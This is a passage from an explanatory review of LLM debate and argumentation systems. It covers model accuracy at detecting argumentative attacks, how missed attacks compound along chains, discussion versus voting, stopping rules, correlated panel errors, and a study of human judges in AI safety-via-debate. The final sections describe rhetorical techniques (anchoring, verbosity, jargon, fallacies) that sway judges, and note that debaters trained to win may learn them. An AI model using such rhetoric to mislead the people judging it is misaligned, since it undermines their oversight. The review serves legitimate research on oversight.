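| Should the client's subsidiary get similar terms? | 2 | Risk and finance |
| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | All three |
| What is the current risk exposure? | 3 | Risk |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | None |

For the last question, each copy attacked the other two, so the grounded extension was empty and each answer formed a preferred extension by itself. The system then showed the user all three answers and the objections to each, instead of choosing one. This is sensible when the disagreement is about priorities, but a judge who must name a winner cannot do the same.

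Four questions about one invented client are too few to show how often such stand-offs occur, and Sadowski and Chudziak did not compare their system with any other. The systems described earlier cannot produce cycles, because ArgLLM, Qnt-Arg and ARGORA build trees and Qlt-Arg orders its attacks by credibility. Their definite verdicts are therefore not evidence of whether, or how often, arguments between models contain circular attacks.

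### How accurately models identify attacks

In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 models pairs of statements from student essays and asked whether the first statement supports the second, attacks it or does neither. Human annotators had marked only 42 of the 2,407 pairs as attacks. The best method had an F1 score of 0.427 on attacks. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real attacks that the model finds with the share of its reported attacks that are real. If the two shares were equal, the model would have found about 18 of the 42 attacks and wrongly labelled about 24 other pairs as attacks.

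In that method, one model first estimates how likely each label is. If it is not confident enough, two others argue for the two most likely labels and a stronger model decides. With the best confidence threshold, 14% of the pairs went to debate. Debating every pair lowered the score on attacks to 0.378, slightly below the first model's 0.383 without debate. The stronger model alone scored 0.412, and with only 42 attacks, a difference this small could be due to chance.

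Essays may be an unusually hard test because their authors seldom attack their own claims, and the Gemini 2.5 models are much weaker than current models. The rules of a debate can also require speakers to say which statement they are attacking, so the judge only has to check the attacks they declare. But this doesn't cover attacks that a speaker has a reason not to declare. For example, when the opponent of the patch called the server's log corrupt, this also defeated the opponent's own argument D.

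In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) also tested whether a model can find mistakes in a finished graph. They took 112 graphs that people had drawn for short texts and damaged copies, for instance by deleting a field or making arguments support one another in a circle. Given three attempts, Gemini 3.7 Flash detected at least 96% of each kind of damage. But it also flagged 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, and its verdict changed between identical requests for 6.2% of the undamaged graphs. It flagged graphs containing exceptions more often, partly because it sometimes classified a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. A conventional program can find the same defects in about a millisecond, without false alarms. Neither check is enough, because a well-formed graph can still omit an attack that appears in the text.

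In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model update an attack graph during a conversation. The model sorts each utterance into one or more of eight types, such as supporting, undermining or revising a claim. They tested four models on a scripted conversation of 13 turns in which engineers look for the cause of a software failure. With full definitions and a summary of the graph so far, the F1 scores ranged from 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the four turns that changed the standing of a claim or revealed something new, where a judge most needs the model to be right, the scores were only 0.47 to 0.83.

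The models did much better when the updates were explicit. In one benchmark, later entries in a long list of facts replace many earlier ones. GPT-4o built a graph from the raw text that matched the correct one almost perfectly at both list lengths tested. With a correct graph, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on simple questions about the current facts rose from 46% to 98%.

The system of He and colleagues also leaves out reinstatement. A rejected argument stays rejected even if its attacker is later defeated, unless somebody restates it. In the patch debate, A would stay rejected after C until the proponent repeated it. This avoids restoring arguments automatically in cases like Horty's millionaire, but it makes the verdict depend on whether anybody remembers to restate an argument that should be accepted.

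### What missed attacks do to a chain

Suppose a model misses each attack in a debate 10% of the time, independently of the others. In the patch debate with A, B and C, A should be in. If the model misses B's attack on A, A is still in, though for the wrong reason. If it records that attack but misses C's attack on B, A is out. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1, so the verdict is wrong 9% of the time.

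In a longer chain, a missed attack disconnects A from everything beyond it, so the verdict on A depends only on the recorded attacks between A and the nearest missed attack. A is out if their number is odd. If the whole chain has an even number of attacks n, A should be in, and the probability of a wrong verdict is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹).

| Attacks in the chain | Chance that A is wrongly out |
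|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 42% |
| Very many | 47% |

A should be out when the chain has an odd number of attacks. On very long chains, however, the model accepts A about 53% of the time whether A should be in or out, so its verdict is almost no help in telling which is correct.

More generally, if the model misses a share m of the attacks, it accepts A in a very long chain with probability 1/(2 − m). The best method would have missed 57% of the attacks in the essays if the precision and recall behind its F1 score were equal. At that rate, it would accept A about 70% of the time, whichever side should win. Missing many attacks favours the proponent because the model often fails to record the attack on A itself.

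Branches can make the verdict more or less reliable. If the stress test H also answers B, the model reaches the wrong verdict only when it misses both answers, and the error rate drops from 9% to 0.9%. If the opponent instead raises a second objection, with its own single answer, the error rate rises to 17%, because missing either answer is enough to reject A. Giving arguments numerical strengths can reduce the effect of these errors, since a distant argument then usually changes A's strength only slightly.

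Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that fails to recognize the relevance of one remark about software versions will probably miss similar remarks, so a second answer to B may offer less protection than this calculation suggests.

### Discussion compared with voting

Many systems described as multi-agent debate have no opposing sides. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and finally take a vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether the discussion adds anything to the vote. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, medicine, logic and other subjects. These are the average accuracies when each copy could read all the answers:

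| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of how an agent changes its mind. Each agent holds some points for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its points. After each round, the agent adds one point to each answer for every agent that gave that answer.

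Suppose five agents each start with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and each adds a point for every one of the five answers given, including its own. On average three of the answers are right, so an agent ends the round with an average of nine points out of 15 for the right answer, or 60%, the same as before. If all five happen to be right, its belief rises to 11/15, or 73%. If all five are wrong, it falls to 6/15, or 40%. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is a martingale. Discussion can change an agent's belief a great deal, but on average it doesn't move that belief towards the truth.

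Discussion can also weaken the vote by making the agents' errors less independent. If five agents are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If discussion leads them all to the same answer, the majority is right only as often as one agent. In some tests, the vote after discussion did worse than one agent. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time without discussion and 67% after five rounds, while a single copy was right 81% of the time. The martingale result doesn't explain why the vote became less accurate than a single copy.

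The theorem assumes that the agents start with the same beliefs and that every answer has equal weight, so a decisive rebuttal counts for no more than a bare assertion. Choi and colleagues found that discussion improved results when they gave correct answers more influence than wrong ones, but outside an experiment a system needs some way to tell which answers are correct. It could do this by recognising successful rebuttals. People seem able to recognise them at least some of the time, since in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, reading debates made people's verdicts more accurate. The theorem does not cover that experiment, because its debaters defended fixed positions before a separate judge.

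In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) accept the theorem's conclusion for questions with known answers, but argue that debate is valuable for questions where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. In their system, each agent keeps a record of its claims and what they depend on, and revises the record after cross-examination. A claim can be no stronger than the weakest item it depends on. The strength of a whole position is the average strength of its n claims multiplied by n/(n + 1).

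Under this formula, one claim of strength 1 gives a position a strength of 0.5, while nine claims of strength 0.6 give it 0.54. An agent can thus strengthen its position by adding claims, without answering any attack. In Giovannelli and Kent's experiments, the value system they gave the adjudicator determined the overall direction of the debates. When there is no known answer, a change in beliefs cannot show that the discussion brought anyone closer to the truth.

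### When opinions stop moving

A designer can use a statistical stopping rule, which ends the discussion once the models' answers or confidence have settled, instead of fixing the number of rounds. A simple version stops when every model's confidence changed by less than five percentage points in the latest round.

In the mathematical model of Choi and colleagues, this rule always ends the discussion eventually, whether or not the agents are right, because an agent's old points increasingly outweigh its new ones. An agent that starts with ten points and gains five per round has 10 + 5t points after round t, so round t moves its belief by less than 5/(10 + 5t). This limit falls to 5% at round 18, so the discussion stops by then.

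A rule like this can save a lot of computation, and it may predict well whether the same models would change their votes in another round. But it doesn't check whether an argument is still unanswered or whether a relevant question is still open, as the Dutch police's system does.

Suppose five models discuss the patch. Four think it is safe because the tests passed and the analyser found nothing. The fifth points out that the analyser ran on an older version of the code. The other four repeat their reasons, and the fifth gives in. All five now agree, and further rounds change nothing. But nobody has answered D, so A is still out under all the usual semantics.

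In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied panels of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that judged whether a text supported a claim. One copy acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as an expert on the subject. They first judged separately, then read one another's arguments and judged again. The panel accepted the claim if two of them accepted it. The sceptic could veto only when no two members agreed, so the other two could outvote the sceptic without answering its objection.

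The second round rarely brought anything new. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from the first-round arguments, and the median difference was 0.068, where 0 means no difference. A copy's confidence in the second round correlated closely with its confidence in the first (0.69) but hardly at all with whether it was right (0.10).

The copies also tended to be wrong about the same claims, especially the advocate and the expert, whose errors had a correlation of 0.86. Rewriting their instructions helped little, and the panel got 49 of 120 test claims wrong under all eight versions that Ji tried. A vote among copies that make the same mistakes will be stable even when it is wrong. Ji suggests that panels may need different models, or members with different evidence.

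Ji's accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the panel used a different model from the single GPT-5 mini it was compared with, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of debate. The panel did 8.5 percentage points better on one of six benchmarks and 4.4 points worse on another, and three of the six differences were too small to be reliable. When Ji changed the single model, the largest gain became a small loss.

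### How presentation sways human judges

In AI debate, a separate judge decides, which removes the pressure on debaters to agree. The judge may still respond to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), using four detective stories with known culprits.

Two language models argued over which of two suspects was guilty. Each side described the case, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal, using only facts from the story. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

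- **Anchoring:** the side kept returning to the facts it had stated first.
- **Verbosity:** it used more words and detail than it needed.
- **Jargon:** it used legal or technical language.
- **Fallacy:** it relied repeatedly on a faulty form of reasoning.

Some rewrites changed the side accusing the real culprit, and others changed the side accusing the innocent suspect. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates. The analysis covered 369 people, each of whom judged one debate without seeing the story and received a bonus for a correct answer.

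People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when Liu and colleagues had rewritten that speaker's case, and 49.7% when they had rewritten the other side's. The average shift towards the rewritten side was half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

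Liu and colleagues kept only the rewrites that moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. Bad rhetoric that had not been selected this way would probably have less effect. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever moves the judge, so a trained debater might find techniques at least as effective.

Judges were not good at noticing the techniques. They reported bias in 55% of the rewritten debates and 49% of the originals. The 30% who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit, because the rewritten side was right about as often as it was wrong.

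Overall, people found the culprit only about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two suspects. The task was deliberately hard, because the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story had suspected most. People who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and those who gave other reasons were right 46% of the time. In a story about a missing necklace, the rates were 85% and 25%. Many who chose wrongly in that story noticed that a colonel had pockets large enough to hide the necklace but overlooked the marks left by the culprit's heels. Some of the overall gap reflects differences between the stories, because people seldom cited physical evidence in the two hardest ones.

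### Speaking first and speaking last

The last speaker had no advantage in this study. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second and had the last word. Before the debates were rewritten, the figures were 75% and 32%. The final rebuttal could not contain new evidence, so it was less likely to overturn the case than an argument like D.

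Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, since the side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But the order within each story never changed, and some stories were much harder than others. Among people who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% for one story to 72% for another. With only four stories, the gap could come largely from a difference in difficulty between the two pairs.

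Other experiments give mixed results on the effect of speaking order. In Irving and colleagues' pixel game, the honest player did better when it moved last. In Ji's panels, the first speaker tended to pull the others towards the verdict its role favoured. Reordering the speakers in these panels changed accuracy by at most four percentage points on five benchmarks, but by eight on the sixth.

Kovařík and Carey's model suggests running every debate in both orders, which would separate the effect of order from that of the question's difficulty.
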